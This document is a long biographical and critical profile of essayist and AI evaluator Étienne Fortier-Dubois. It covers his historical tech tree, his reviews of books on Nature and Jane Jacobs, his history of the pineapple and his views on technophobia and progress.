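# Étienne Fortier-Dubois: essayist, AI evaluation specialist and builder of the historical tech tree

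## Who is Étienne Fortier-Dubois, and how did he come to write about technology?

Étienne Fortier-Dubois is a writer and programmer in Montreal. He publishes Hopeful Monsters, a newsletter on culture and technology, and tests AI systems for Elicit, a startup building an AI research assistant. He also made the historical tech tree, an interactive timeline of inventions and the connections between them, which he released in May 2025 and wrote about in Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*. He has been a fellow at the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit, and in his profile there, *Étienne Fortier-Dubois*, he says he is known for the tree and for "way too much interest in the history of the pineapple".

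Fortier-Dubois came from evolutionary biology to the two fields that recur throughout his career, progress studies and AI evaluation. Progress studies is a movement of writers and researchers who study what causes scientific, technological and economic progress, and who want more of it. AI evaluation means testing how well an AI system performs a defined task.

### Biology at McGill, Uppsala and Montpellier

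Fortier-Dubois studied biology at McGill University in Montreal from 2010 to 2013, with a minor in computer science. According to *resume*, his career summary on GitHub, his undergraduate thesis was on toads and sexual dimorphism (the physical differences between males and females of a species). He also took a field course on dinosaur paleontology in Saskatchewan, and in the summer of 2013 he wrote a computer simulation of food chains.

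From 2014 to 2016 he took the Erasmus Mundus master's in evolutionary biology, a European programme in which students gain research experience at several universities. He spent two semesters at Uppsala in Sweden, one at Montpellier in France and one at Harvard. At Uppsala he worked in paleontology, studying fossil fish and data from Siberia. At Montpellier he built theoretical models of biological innovation, the process by which living things come to have new traits. This is his earliest known work on innovation, which he now writes about in technology.

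### The Harvard project

At Harvard he did the last project of his master's under Joe Henrich, who studies how human culture evolves. The project depended on a phylogeny, which is a branching diagram of descent from common ancestors. Biologists draw phylogenies of species, and linguists draw them of languages. On Harvard's *Étienne Fortier-Dubois* page, he describes using one built from vocabulary lists.

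Such a list gives the words for the same basic meanings in many languages. The word for "hand" is *hand* in English and Swedish, *Hand* in German, *main* in French and *mano* in Spanish. For each of a hundred or more meanings, linguists mark which words descend from the same older word. A computer then searches for the trees that best account for the pattern. Languages that share many inherited words end up on neighbouring branches.

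The researcher then adds cultural practices to the tree. Each language at the tip of a branch represents the society that speaks it, and the researcher records whether that society has a given practice. Fortier-Dubois mentions religion, government and food preferences.

Then comes the working backwards. Nobody can observe what a society did if it left no records, so the researcher assumes a simple model of change: along each branch, a society that lacks the practice has some chance of picking it up, and a society that has it has some chance of dropping it. Bayes' theorem turns the pattern at the tips into a probability for the ancestor:

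P(ancestor had it | descendants) ∝ P(descendants | ancestor had it) × P(ancestor had it)

In an example with invented numbers, an ancestor has two descendants, and the starting odds that it had a certain practice are even. The practice survives a branch with probability 0.9, and appears on a branch that began without it with probability 0.2. The probability that both descendants have the practice is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the ancestor had it and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it didn't. So if both have it, the probability that the ancestor did too is 0.81/0.85, or about 95%. If only one has it, the corresponding probabilities are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability that the ancestor had it drops to 36%. A real analysis does the same over the whole tree, and averages over many versions of the tree and the rates of change because both are uncertain.

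Fortier-Dubois wanted to know whether this is a proper way to study culture at all. The calculation assumes that practices pass from a parent society to its daughter societies along with the words, but often they don't. A religion can spread across several language families in a few centuries, and a people can adopt a conqueror's language and go on cooking as before. In such cases, the calculation still produces a precise-looking probability for an ancestor that may have had nothing to do with the practice. Practices that change quickly are also a problem, because the living societies then provide hardly any information about the ancestral one.

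A tree does help researchers compare related societies, because it lets them account for the fact that these societies are not independent cases. The method may also work for only some practices, which researchers can check wherever an ancestral society left written records. Fortier-Dubois states the question on the Harvard page but gives no result.

### Computer science, software and Elicit

In 2017 he went back to McGill for a full degree in computer science, which he finished in 2018. For most of the first year he also managed data on cancer patients for the Rossy Cancer Network, which works with McGill's hospitals.

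In the summer of 2018, Fortier-Dubois worked on a research project under Joelle Pineau and Audrey Durand that was close to his current work. The project aimed to use measures of patients' frailty to predict how they would fare after vascular surgery. With few patients and many possible measures, a statistical model easily fits coincidental patterns. Fortier-Dubois used software to mine the medical literature on vascular surgery and trained a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted set of measures into a probability. He reports that text mining can help to choose the measures in advance when patient data are scarce.

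He then worked as a developer at Druide informatique, a language-software company, from February 2019 to February 2021. He worked on an internal application that linguists use to maintain dictionary data, and on ways to present homophones, synonyms and rhymes to users. After about twenty months of freelance work, he joined Elicit in October 2022.

Elicit uses large language models, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots, to help people with scientific research, partly by extracting specific information from papers. Fortier-Dubois describes his job as managing "gold standard" data, running evaluations and adjusting prompts to keep the quality of the output high. Gold standard data consists of answers that people have worked out and evaluators treat as correct. At Elicit, these answers come from contractors and customers.

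To test whether a system can report how many patients took part in a clinical trial, for example, people read a few hundred papers and record the right number for each. The system reads the same papers, and the evaluator counts how often its number matches. Someone then rewords the prompt and runs the system again to see whether the score improves. Counting patients is an easy case. Two competent readers may disagree about a paper's main finding, and then the evaluator must also decide what a correct answer would look like. Errors in the human answers, known as the gold standard, also distort the score, because the system loses marks where it was right and the human was wrong.

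Fortier-Dubois mentioned "AI research assistants like Elicit, where I work" in a May 2026 New Books Network interview, *The Universal Tech Tree*, which is the most recent dated evidence of his employment. In the same answer, he said he is not close to formal research environments and doesn't know exactly how AI is changing them.

### Early writing, and a project for better papers

Fortier-Dubois's first language is French, and he has a dormant blog in it. In English he wrote Dark Gray Matters, which his current newsletter more or less replaced. Both appear on an undated version of his personal site, *Étienne's home page*. According to that version, he was in the first On Deck Writer Fellowship, a programme for people who write online.

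Fortier-Dubois became a regular at Interintellect, which organises salons for intellectual discussion. From December 2020 he hosted more than ten of them, and he worked for the organisation part-time for five months, mostly on its website. He also wrote about the salons. At the end of 2021 he looked back on the year in "Seven Salons About Ted Chiang", about the American science-fiction author. With two friends he founded The Classical Futurist, a monthly online magazine that looked at the future through classical antiquity, but he has since left it. According to his résumé, he has also finished four novels, all unpublished, and published three short stories.

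The most ambitious of these ventures was the Journal of Accessible and Well-Written Science (JAWWS), a project about how scientists write for one another rather than for the public. Fortier-Dubois looked for ways to make research papers less tiring to read, and he wanted the project to produce examples of better writing as well as advice. He also studied how today's norms of scientific publishing developed. New Science, a nonprofit that supports research, gave him funding, and he wrote an article on scientific style for the magazine Works in Progress. His résumé lists JAWWS as on hiatus.

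### The review of *Making Nature*

The review that brought Fortier-Dubois to a larger audience also dealt with the historical half of that project. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a contest in which readers submit book reviews and vote on the finalists without knowing who wrote them. One finalist, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), covered *Making Nature*, a 2015 history of the journal *Nature* by the historian Melinda Baldwin. Scott Alexander's *Book Review Contest 2022 Winners* (2022) identified Fortier-Dubois as the reviewer. The review did not win a prize, but Alexander praised its analysis of the trend as going "far beyond even what was in the book".

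Fortier-Dubois asks why *Nature* is so prestigious, and first argues that neither selectivity nor age explains it. The journal accepts fewer than one submission in ten, but if selectivity were enough, anyone could launch a great journal by turning papers away. *Nature* dates from 1869, but the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* is two centuries older, and *Cell*, which ranks with *Nature* and *Science* at the top of the profession, dates only from 1974.

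His own answer starts with *Nature*'s failure to reach the public. Norman Lockyer, an astronomer and civil servant, founded the journal so that scientists could explain their work to lay readers, but within three years those readers were complaining that they couldn't follow it. Scientists liked it because it could print a letter within a week and the replies a week later, which suited anyone who wanted an argument or needed to establish a claim to a discovery. Other weeklies had more subscribers, but *Nature* had the right ones, because Lockyer recruited eminent contributors and enjoyed a quarrel, and because the journal covered every science while keeping a professional readership. Its owner and publisher, Macmillan, also kept it going at a loss for thirty years.

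*Nature* was still not prestigious in the 1960s, when a scientist who announced a result there still had to write it up fully in a more serious journal. Fortier-Dubois dates the change to the 1970s. The journal published about 35% of submissions in 1974 and 12.5% by the end of the 1980s. Its rank by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, rose from 109th in 1975 to 49th in 1980. He points to *Cell* as the cause. Its editor, Ben Lewin, wanted long papers that settled big questions, and he rejected most submissions. On Fortier-Dubois's account, scientists began to care where they published, and *Nature* and *Science* were the journals best placed to benefit.

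Baldwin does not make this argument. Fortier-Dubois takes the part about *Cell* from a 2017 article in *The Guardian*, and he says he found hardly anything else to support it. The case for a shift in the 1970s is much stronger than the case that *Cell* caused it. He also gives a rival explanation, that submissions from abroad were growing and the editors had to reject more papers to stay fast. The acceptance rate took about fifteen years to fall, which looks more like a gradual change than one that came "almost overnight". The impact factors cannot settle the question because the first full list dates from 1975, so there is no earlier trend for comparison.

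He concludes that if journal prestige has ruled science for only fifty years, scientists can reform it. This mattered a great deal for JAWWS, because a project to change how papers are written has little chance if the customs of publishing are fixed. But the review also contains the main reason for doubt. Fortier-Dubois describes prestige as a self-sustaining loop in which authors want to publish in *Nature* because other good authors do. The web removed the journal's speed advantage but left its prestige intact. Such a custom can be very hard to change even if it is recent, and writing more clearly does nothing for a scientist's career unless prestigious journals reward it.

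### From Atlas of Wonders and Monsters to Hopeful Monsters

By then he had his own newsletter, which was on Substack by the end of 2021 under the name Atlas of Wonders and Monsters. He posted every week, for more than 100 consecutive weeks according to his résumé and 210 according to the later Roots of Progress profile. The longer run must include posts from before the newsletter was renamed *Hopeful Monsters*. Reletter, a commercial newsletter directory, lists 225 issues and still classes it as weekly, although the newest issue listed there was two months old.

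The newsletter was renamed sometime between September 2023 and August 2025. It still had its old name when Alexander announced the results of the 2023 contest, in which Fortier-Dubois took third place with a review of *Cities and the Wealth of Nations*. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's entry on *Atlas of Wonders and Monsters* dates the announcement to 15 September 2023. By August 2025, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News was linking to the newsletter at its new address, hopefulmons.com, while complaining about what the historical tech tree counts as a technology.

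Fortier-Dubois writes about other subjects as well as technology. His work includes a case against the American date format, an essay that imagines a Carthaginian victory over Rome, a review of a book on Mozart as a performer and a post describing common tech jobs as cabals of Mesoamerican wizards. He says he is drawn to the historical, cultural and evolutionary side of technological progress.

The new name comes from his first field. The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt used "hopeful monster" for an organism that a single large mutation has made very different from its parents. Most such organisms die or leave no offspring, but Goldschmidt proposed that occasionally one suits a new way of life and founds a new species, as Lyons-Weiler explains in *"Hopeful Monsters", Saltationism, and Other Useful Ideas in Evolutionary Theory*. The prevailing view was that species arise from small changes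 building up slowly. Biologists call a mutation with such a large effect a macromutation. The newsletter's tagline, "Culture, technology, and other macromutations", counts new ideas and inventions as macromutations too.

As a theory of invention, this would conflict with what Fortier-Dubois says elsewhere. When the New Books Network interviewer asked him for the biggest misconception about technological progress, he chose the belief that new things arrive fully formed from the mind of a genius, when they actually come from false starts, borrowed ideas and many small improvements.

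## How does the historical tech tree work, and what can it show?

Fortier-Dubois told the New Books Network that he started the historical tech tree because "history is too big". Writers usually deal with this by choosing one place, period or theme. He wanted to see all of history at once, so he was willing to give up the detail of a narrative and draw a diagram.

In 1846 Emma Willard drew the Temple of Time, which fits all of history since the Creation, dated to 4004 BC, into a picture of a classical temple. Our World in Data, a website about long-run global trends, has a spiral timeline of technology that begins with stone tools 3.4 million years ago. Fortier-Dubois objects that such timelines usually leave out the connections, so a viewer learns when each thing appeared but not what it came from.

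He found the connections in a video game and a television series. The game was Sid Meier's Civilization (1991), which made the tech tree famous, though the idea came from a 1980 board game. Players research one advance at a time, and most advances have prerequisites. Trevor Owens explains that in Civilization II, a player must discover the alphabet before writing, and both writing and a code of laws before literacy.

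The series was James Burke's *Connections*, a 1970s British programme that followed chains of inventions across the centuries. Fortier-Dubois thinks the format limited Burke, because a programme can tell only one story at a time and subjects such as the astrolabe and the vacuum belong in several. In the 2000s Burke launched the Knowledge Web, a huge graph of people and ideas with paths such as the one from Mozart to the helicopter, but the app no longer seems to be available. Fortier-Dubois sees his own project as a successor. It is narrower, covering only technology, and is organised along a timeline.

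### Why it isn't strictly a tree

The historical tech tree is really a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows in which no path leads back to its start. In a true tree, no point has more than one parent. The phylogenies Fortier-Dubois worked with as a student are true trees, because each branch splits off from a single older one.

Inventions often build on several earlier ones. Fortier-Dubois traces the punch card to both paper and musical organs. Weavers in Lyon used punch cards to program looms that made patterned silk. This led to the Jacquard loom, then to Charles Babbage's designs for calculating machines, and on towards the computer. Another line runs from silk through artificial silk and cellophane to Scotch tape, which physicists used in 2004 to isolate graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

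The arrows can't form a loop as long as each one runs from an earlier date to a later one. If A led to B and B led to A, each would have to be older than the other. Real technologies do go round in circles, though. In *Historical Tech Tree*, a discussion that the user louisfd94 started on Hacker News in August 2025, a reader described Leonardo da Vinci's machine for cutting screws. Two existing screws drive the cutter, and the new thread comes out as roughly the average of theirs. If p₁(θ) and p₂(θ) are the pitches of the old screws at each angle of rotation, the pitch of the new one is:

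p₃(θ) = (p₁(θ) + p₂(θ)) / 2

The random errors partly cancel. The operator cuts two such screws, puts them into the machine in place of the old ones, turns one end to end so that their errors no longer line up, and cuts an even better screw. The screws and the machine therefore improve each other. A directed acyclic graph can represent this only as a chain, with a new point for every generation. Fortier-Dubois gives the screw-cutting lathe one point and one date, which avoids the loop but leaves out how the precision came about.

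### What goes in, and at what date

Fortier-Dubois defines a technology as a piece of knowledge that people intentionally create for a practical purpose and put into physical form. This rules out art, sports, philosophy, political events and business models. He thinks critics were right to complain that the Civilization games counted democracy and ceremonial burial as technologies. He admits that his definition has many exceptions. Inventors discovered the vulcanisation of rubber by luck, people value musical instruments for more than their practical use, and software is hardly physical.

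In the August thread, a former archaeologist who posts as AlotOfReading questioned his use of the word "intentionally". The tree includes nixtamalisation, a treatment that makes maize much more nutritious, but the people who did it probably followed custom without knowing that it prevented malnutrition. Early glassmakers also followed fixed rituals, using sand from particular places, without knowing which steps mattered. If inventions counted only when their makers understood them, much ancient technology would have to be removed from the tree, so the definition works better if it requires only that the makers intended to make the thing.

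Fortier-Dubois mostly relies on Wikipedia to decide how finely to divide technologies. A technology with its own page probably deserves a place in the tree, provided it lets people do something new. He took the first several hundred entries from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He then went from article to article, noting where an invention was described as an improvement, application or consequence of another, and turned to scholarly work when a claim looked doubtful. He eventually wants every piece of data to have a reference to a primary source.

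He chose to do this research by hand instead of having a language model mine Wikipedia for inventions and links, mainly because he wanted to learn the history himself. He did use AI coding agents to build the interactive display. A Hacker News reader had built a similar project, CauseGraph, using databases derived from or linked to Wikipedia. CauseGraph covers far more than technology, and its maker accepts that it has many more errors.

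Visitors can search the site by field, year or person (Dawson, *Historical tech tree*), and each entry links to Wikipedia and to the technologies before and after it. In a typical view, a visitor who selects electromagnetic induction, from 1831, sees lines running to the dynamo and to alternating current (Dan, 2025, *Historical Tech Tree*).

Every entry needs a single year. For ancient inventions, Fortier-Dubois uses the earliest evidence, so a new find can change the date. For modern ones, he prefers the first practical version, and he gives the light-emitting diode as a hard case. Oleg Losev had a working one in the Soviet Union in 1927. In 1962, Texas Instruments reinvented it for infrared light and General Electric for visible red light. Hewlett-Packard made the first practical displays in 1968. The rule seems to exclude 1927, but the choice between 1962 and 1968 depends on whether "practical"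 means a useful component or a useful product.

The rule also excludes some famous objects. A reader of Open Culture's *A Visualization of the History of Technology* (2025) complained that 1859 was far too late for the first rechargeable battery, citing ancient vessels that some people believe were batteries. Fortier-Dubois replied in the comments that he needed one specific year that matched a specific piece of evidence, and that curiosities like the Baghdad "battery" usually don't make it in.

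When several people invent the same thing independently, he shows only the first, unless the later versions had different consequences. Writing therefore has more than one entry. Applying this rule takes a lot of judgement in cases like anaesthesia. According to *What If Beddoes & Davy Had Attempted Surgical Anesthesia In 1799?* (Wright 2015), a medical student named William Clarke used ether for a tooth extraction in January 1842. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, removed a tumour under ether that March and went on using it, but published nothing until 1849. William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston in October 1846, and within a year surgeons in many countries had taken it up. Long's was arguably the first practical version, but the practice spread from Morton's demonstration, so a single entry at 1842 would give the correct date but trace later anaesthesia to the wrong event.

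### From the revolver to the film camera

The Asterisk essay opens with a chain of three links from a handgun to the movie camera. Guns with revolving barrels existed by the sixteenth century, and Samuel Colt later made the revolver a mass-produced commercial success. In 1874 the French astronomer Pierre Janssen wanted to photograph Venus crossing the Sun, which required several pictures in quick succession. He built a camera that looked like a large telescope, with a revolving mechanism inside, and called it the photographic revolver. Fortier-Dubois states as fact that the mechanism came from Colt's gun, and adds that nobody had used revolving parts in photography or astronomy before.

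Fortier-Dubois also states as fact that Janssen influenced Étienne-Jules Marey, a scientist who studied bodies in motion. Marey's version was the photographic gun, which had a long barrel like a firearm's. Eadweard Muybridge's 1878 photographs of a galloping horse also influenced Marey, so the photographic gun has at least two parents.

The link from Marey to Thomas Edison is weaker. They met at the 1889 world's fair in Paris, but nobody knows what they discussed. In 1891 Edison and William Dickson invented the kinetograph, which historians generally consider the first movie camera. Fortier-Dubois says Marey's design "likely" inspired it, based on the meeting and the timing.

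The links also differ in kind. Fortier-Dubois's description on the site, quoted by OEG Connect, lists prerequisites, improvements and inspirations among the connections. In Civilization an arrow means a prerequisite, and anyone who reads the historical tree the same way will think that photography needed guns. The New Books Network's introduction to its interview contains this mistake ("without the gun, we wouldn't have the camera"), although people were taking photographs long before Janssen borrowed anything from Colt.

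In a June 2025 Hacker News discussion of the essay, one reader proposed a useful distinction between "substantial" and "accidental" dependencies. Photography depended substantially on optics and the chemistry of silver, while firearms affected only the form that some cameras took. Colt's contribution looks accidental in this sense, since Janssen could presumably have found a rotating mechanism elsewhere, but the tree records the source he actually used.

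### The Geissler tube

The Geissler tube is closer to a substantial dependency. In 1857 Heinrich Geissler, a glassblower and scientific instrument maker in Bonn, produced a glass tube of low-pressure gas that glowed when an electric current passed through it. It was a novelty, like a plasma globe today. But physicists used a variant, the Crookes tube, to discover the electron in 1897, and the same line of devices led to x-rays, neon lighting, the cathode-ray tube and, in 1904, the thermionic diode, which began electronics. Fortier-Dubois calls the Geissler tube the most underrated invention in history, although he concedes that one could equally name glass blowing before it or the vacuum tube after it.

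It fits awkwardly under his own rules, because a pretty toy has little more practical purpose than the Baghdad "battery". It belongs on the tree because of what came later, which is a sensible reason to include it. But if a curiosity is included only when it led to something important, the tree can't show how often curiosities turn out to be important.

A Hacker News reader used GPT-5 to count ancestors and descendants in the tree's August 2025 data. The high-vacuum tube had the most direct descendants, with 13. With indirect links included, control of fire had the most descendants, with 585, and the robotaxi had the most ancestors, with 253. The tree then had a little over 1,900 technologies, so fewer than a third were recorded as descendants of fire. The true share must be far higher, since anything containing metal, glass or fired clay needs fire somewhere in its history. These rankings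 depend heavily on which links Fortier-Dubois had entered.

### How the tree has grown

In the Asterisk essay, Fortier-Dubois counts over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections. He must have made that count well before the essay came out, because Open Culture already reported higher figures in June 2025. Downes (2025) quotes the site's mid-July count in *Historical Tech Tree*, and Fortier-Dubois gave the New Books Network his latest figures in May 2026.

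| Source of the count | Technologies | Connections | Connections per technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterisk essay, mid-2025 | over 1,550 | over 1,700 | 1.1 |
| Open Culture, June 2025 | 1,886 | 2,180 | 1.16 |
| Downes, July 2025 | 1,919 | 2,239 | 1.17 |
| New Books Network, May 2026 | 2,250 | 3,000 | 1.3 |

In a true tree the last column would be just under 1, because everything except the root has exactly one parent. In May 2026 there were 750 more connections than inventions, so at least 750 connections give an invention a second or further parent.

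Between July 2025 and May 2026, Fortier-Dubois added about 331 technologies and 761 connections, or 2.3 connections for each new technology. He was connecting new entries more thoroughly, filling in links between old ones, or probably both. The average number of parents per technology rose from 1.1 to 1.3, which makes the tree a better record but doesn't mean that technology itself became more interconnected. An average of 1.3 still looks low for inventions that combine many parts.

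### Does a tech tree make history look inevitable?

Critics of the Civilization games have long said that tech trees make progress look linear, predetermined and directed towards a goal. Players can see which technologies lie ahead and aim for them, which no inventor could do. Fortier-Dubois accepts the criticism but says it applies mostly to choices designers make so the game works. A historical tree doesn't have to offer players interesting decisions.

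The need to stay legible also shapes game tech trees. In *Dev Journal 116 The Tech Tree in the Room*, a designer of the Galactic Civilizations games writes that the most expressive layout for forty technologies is unreadable at eighty and unusable at 120. His games use parallel tracks because those can grow. Some of the straight lines in game trees are therefore a way to fit the screen, and Fortier-Dubois faces the same constraint with nearly twenty times as many entries. In August 2025, readers complained of vast empty spaces and asked for a way to zoom out, and he had added one by May 2026.

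His reply on linearity is convincing, because the tree leads from silk to both the computer and graphene. He also has a fair case on predetermination, because a record of ancestry, like a family tree, doesn't imply that the descendants had to exist. The dates can even count against inevitability. Glassblowers were at work about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is a painting from 1338. Unless earlier hourglasses have left no trace, people had the glass for well over a thousand years without making one.

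The harder objection came from a Hacker News reader called UncleMeat, who said that the approach "eliminates all contingency from the past". UncleMeat had first said that such a project was a job for a historian, though historians tend not to like the approach. Fortier-Dubois replied that they won't do it if they don't like it, which he thinks is a mistake on their part, and that he hadn't heard much from them since the release. UncleMeat was also troubled that Fortier-Dubois was not in touch with historians of science.

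UncleMeat overstates it, but the tree does leave out most of what failed. In *Technology as a Search Problem*, Potter (2026) describes invention as a search through an enormous space of possible designs, nearly all of which don't work. He borrows an estimate from the economist Matt Clancy, who used the 272 named equations listed on Wikipedia as a rough count of the regularities in nature that a technology might use. Since an inventor can use or ignore each one, there are 2²⁷² combinations, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the universe. Many people built flying machines in the nineteenth century that never flew. A tree that dates the aeroplane by its first practical version includes the Wright brothers but few of those attempts, so each step looks much more obvious than it was to the people who took it.

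### What is missing

Fortier-Dubois says the tree has little on how technologies spread or gradually improve. It includes the Chinese invention of the compass and the dry compass that Europeans developed in the thirteenth century, but not how the compass spread between them. After the Benz car of 1885, it includes only new kinds of car, such as the hybrid of 1900. One reader found nothing on batteries since 1985, although batteries have improved enormously since then through small steps.

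Other gaps are unfinished work. Readers in the August thread found that coverage of metallurgy was thin and that the gas turbine seemed to have no ancestors. Another noticed that Chinese writing had no descendants and suspected a Western bias in the sources. Fortier-Dubois replied that when an entry has no ancestors or no descendants, it is "almost always just missing data", and he added a link from Chinese writing to woodblock printing. This also made everything descended from woodblock printing a descendant of Chinese writing. He treats the gaps as accidents, but they can still create a bias if he and Wikipedia's editors know some regions better than others.

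Wikipedia's errors carry over as well. A reader found that its date for the screw-cutting lathe was about 25 years out, and that the tree had the same wrong date. Fortier-Dubois corrected the tree's date to 1800. Such mistakes are easy to fix once someone spots them, but the gaps in textiles are harder to fix. Clothing had a single entry. One reader pointed out that every stitch and knot was somebody's invention, and that most were probably made by women whom nobody recorded. Cloth also rots, while stone and metal last, so a rule that requires one year and one piece of evidence will always favour durable things.

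Doubts about single links also add up along a chain. If each of ten links has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole chain has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being right. A second route between the same two inventions would make it more likely that they are related. These figures are only illustrative, but the same reasoning makes the revolver's influence on Janssen a safer claim than its influence on cinema.

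For the same reasons, the number of entries in a period is a poor measure of how inventive it was. In June 2025 a Hacker News reader noticed that the tree was dense from 1880 to 1980 and thinner afterwards, and wondered whether exploration had slowed or the data was biased. It's impossible to tell from the tree, because Fortier-Dubois looks for things that already have a Wikipedia page and recognisable consequences, and recent inventions have had less time to acquire either.

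## What does he argue about progress and AI?

Fortier-Dubois wants more technological progress and thinks the main obstacle is cultural. In May 2026 he told the New Books Network that much of the developed world has become "increasingly technophobic" over the last half-century or so. He said the progress movement exists to fight this and that he wholeheartedly agrees with the movement.

His formal tie to the movement is a fellowship with the Roots of Progress Institute (2025), which chose him and 30 other writers from over 400 applicants for that year's Blog-Building Intensive. The institute's *Applications are now open for the 2025 Roots of Progress Blog-Building Intensive* (2025) describes a free ten-week online course, from late July to October, that takes 10 to 15 hours a week. Fellows publish four essays, one every other week, and get comments from a professional editor, the institute's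 staff and each other. They also meet advisers such as the economist Tyler Cowen, and afterwards attend a conference of about 300 people in San Francisco.

The course teaches writing, and fellows choose their own subjects. Another 2025 fellow was Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who writes about AI safety. Fortier-Dubois had already written two long pieces on what causes progress, one about a fruit and one about cities.

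### The pineapple and the uses of luxury

*King of fruits* (Works in Progress, 2025) is his history of the pineapple, which eighteenth-century hosts rented for dinner parties and supermarkets now sell to anyone. Columbus's crew found pineapples in 1493, but all but one of those they loaded for home rotted during the seven-week voyage. A pineapple doesn't ripen after harvest, so growers must pick it just before it starts to decay, and ships were too slow to bring ripe ones to Europe. Live plants could survive the crossing, but a plant takes two or three years to produce a single fruit and needs tropical warmth the whole time.

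Rich Europeans tried to grow pineapples anyway. Agnes Block, a Dutch horticulturist, may have been the first to succeed, in about 1685, and commissioned a medal to celebrate. Over the following century, gardeners improved their hothouses with better glass, mercury thermometers, chimney flues and tanner's bark, which slowly gives off heat as it decomposes. In 1764, growing a pineapple in England cost about £80, or roughly £12,000 today. Hosts displayed the same pineapple for weeks until it began to rot.

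Steamships ended this, because by the 1830s they could cross the Atlantic in two to four weeks, fast enough for ripe fruit. In 1842 one company shipped 1,000 pineapples from the Bahamas to Liverpool and sent most of them on to London by rail. By 1845 Londoners could buy a slice for a penny. English growers could still produce fruit all year in hothouses, while the tropics produced it only in summer. But in 1874 growers in the Azores found by chance that burning dead leaves in a greenhouse makes pineapples flower, and in the 1880s refrigerated ships arrived. James Dole was shipping canned pineapple from Hawaii by 1903, and in 1911 he hired the engineer Henry Ginaca, whose machine increased the number of pineapples a cannery could process from 10–15 a minute to about 50.

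Fortier-Dubois concludes that luxury is "self-defeating". People want a luxury partly because it shows that they can afford it. Their demand gives entrepreneurs a reason to supply it more cheaply. Poorer buyers then enjoy what is left of its prestige, until the prestige disappears and only the cheap product remains. He even says that the pineapple became common only because its prestige drove so many innovations.

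His own history doesn't support the word "only". There were 240 pence in a pound, so the £80 of 1764 was 19,200 pence. If a pineapple makes twenty slices, a whole one sold for about 20 pence in 1845, about a thousandth as much. The comparison is rough, because the £80 includes building the hothouse and the imported fruit was often small and poor. Still, most of the fall came from importing pineapples from places where they grow easily, and nobody developed the steamship to carry pineapples. Railways, refrigeration and cans were general inventions too. The *Dunedin* was carrying meat when it proved in 1881 that refrigerated ships could work.

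The hothouse owed much more to the fashion, but cheap imports made hothouses largely unnecessary. By the early twentieth century the fruit's prestige was even holding back sales, since housewives couldn't justify something so grand as an everyday expense, and the Hawaiian companies had to advertise heavily to change their minds. Luxury seems to have helped in a narrower way, by funding the first attempts when no ordinary buyer could have and by giving importers a fruit that people already wanted. The Azores discovery also supports his argument, because it happened in a greenhouse.

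Fortier-Dubois lists other former luxuries, including aluminium, purple dye, spices, mirrors, ice and celery, all of which fell in price. To show that luxury drives progress, he would also need to look at luxuries that stayed expensive and at goods that became cheap although no aristocrat ever wanted them. He makes an exception for things in inherently limited supply, such as property near Central Park, but almost any luxury that stays expensive could be explained that way. Synthetic purple dye owed its success to both accident and existing demand. William Perkin discovered it by accident in 1856 while trying to make the malaria drug quinine, but he could sell it because people already prized the colour.

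The essay begins with a newer luxury, a pink pineapple that the food company Del Monte spent 16 years engineering and put on sale in 2020 for $49. Fortier-Dubois finds it slightly absurd. He suggests that people might one day choose among dozens of pineapple colours, as they now do with tomatoes.

### Jane Jacobs and the case for small places

While the pineapple essay is about why people pay for new things, his review of Jane Jacobs's *Cities and the Wealth of Nations* is largely about where new things come from. The review came third in the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest. Jacobs, a writer best known for attacking large urban renewal schemes, argued in 1984 that economists are wrong to study nations, because economic development happens in cities.

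Fortier-Dubois explains the main process, import replacement, through colonial Boston. The town sold timber and fish and bought its metal tools from European cities, mostly London. Then some Bostonians built an ironworks. They couldn't compete with London's toolmakers, but they could sell to their neighbours and to other American towns that were about as poor. With metal parts available locally, Bostonians found it easier to make other things they had been importing. They could also spend the money from timber and fish on newer European goods, which they later learned to make too.

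Jacobs thought that a city's currency should push it to do this. If Venice sold less salt abroad, its ducat lost value, imports became expensive and Venetians had a reason to make the goods themselves. Detroit has no currency of its own. Suppose it buys $10 billion more from abroad than it sells, while Houston sells $10 billion more than it buys. The two cancel out, the dollar doesn't move, and imports cost Detroit as much as before. Jacobs thought this was why large countries tend to concentrate their wealth in one city, the only one big enough for the national currency to suit it.

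Governments then try to help the declining regions through welfare and military spending, which in her view drains the productive cities and makes things worse. Her solution was for regions to separate peacefully before decline sets in, as Norway did from Sweden in 1905. She had made the same case for Quebec in an earlier book, *The Question of Separatism*, which Fortier-Dubois also reviews. He agrees with her that nations will never accept such separations.

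He calls *Cities and the Wealth of Nations* one of the best essays he has read. He finds her argument for treating cities as the basic unit correct as far as he can see, but "a bit tautological", and he grants that other readers had a point when they called her case for small countries thin. The currency argument also has a gap, because wages and rents in Detroit can fall even if the dollar doesn't, and cheap labour and empty buildings also give people a reason to produce things locally. The theory works only if these prices adjust too slowly or too little to have the same effect as a cheaper currency.

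Her defence of smallness is the important part for technology. Small places can fail without bringing everyone down, and many small places together try more things than one large place. Fortier-Dubois adds that Europe, divided into many countries since the Middle Ages, became far more advanced than China, which has more often been a single state. This is only one comparison, and the two regions differed in many other ways, but he returns to the idea in his account of what could go wrong now.

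### Technophobia, monoculture and fertility

When the New Books Network asked him for the biggest risks to technological progress over the next decade, Fortier-Dubois answered "Cultural forces, perhaps?" The first is hostility to technology, which he thinks will slow progress if it continues. He gives no measure of this hostility in the interview, but his examples in the Asterisk essay include the anti-vaccine movement, people who prefer lifestyle changes to GLP-1 drugs as a way to fight obesity, and people who would rather fight climate change by ending capitalism than by geoengineering. He thinks this hostility exists partly because few people understand how technology develops, so everything around them feels vaguely magical and hard to trust.

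He admits that there are many other reasons, and for geoengineering they matter a lot. Someone can know the history of invention well and still worry about the side effects of cooling the planet, or about who would control the temperature. If ignorance were the main cause, people should be more willing to accept new technologies after spending an afternoon with the historical tech tree, which a survey could check.

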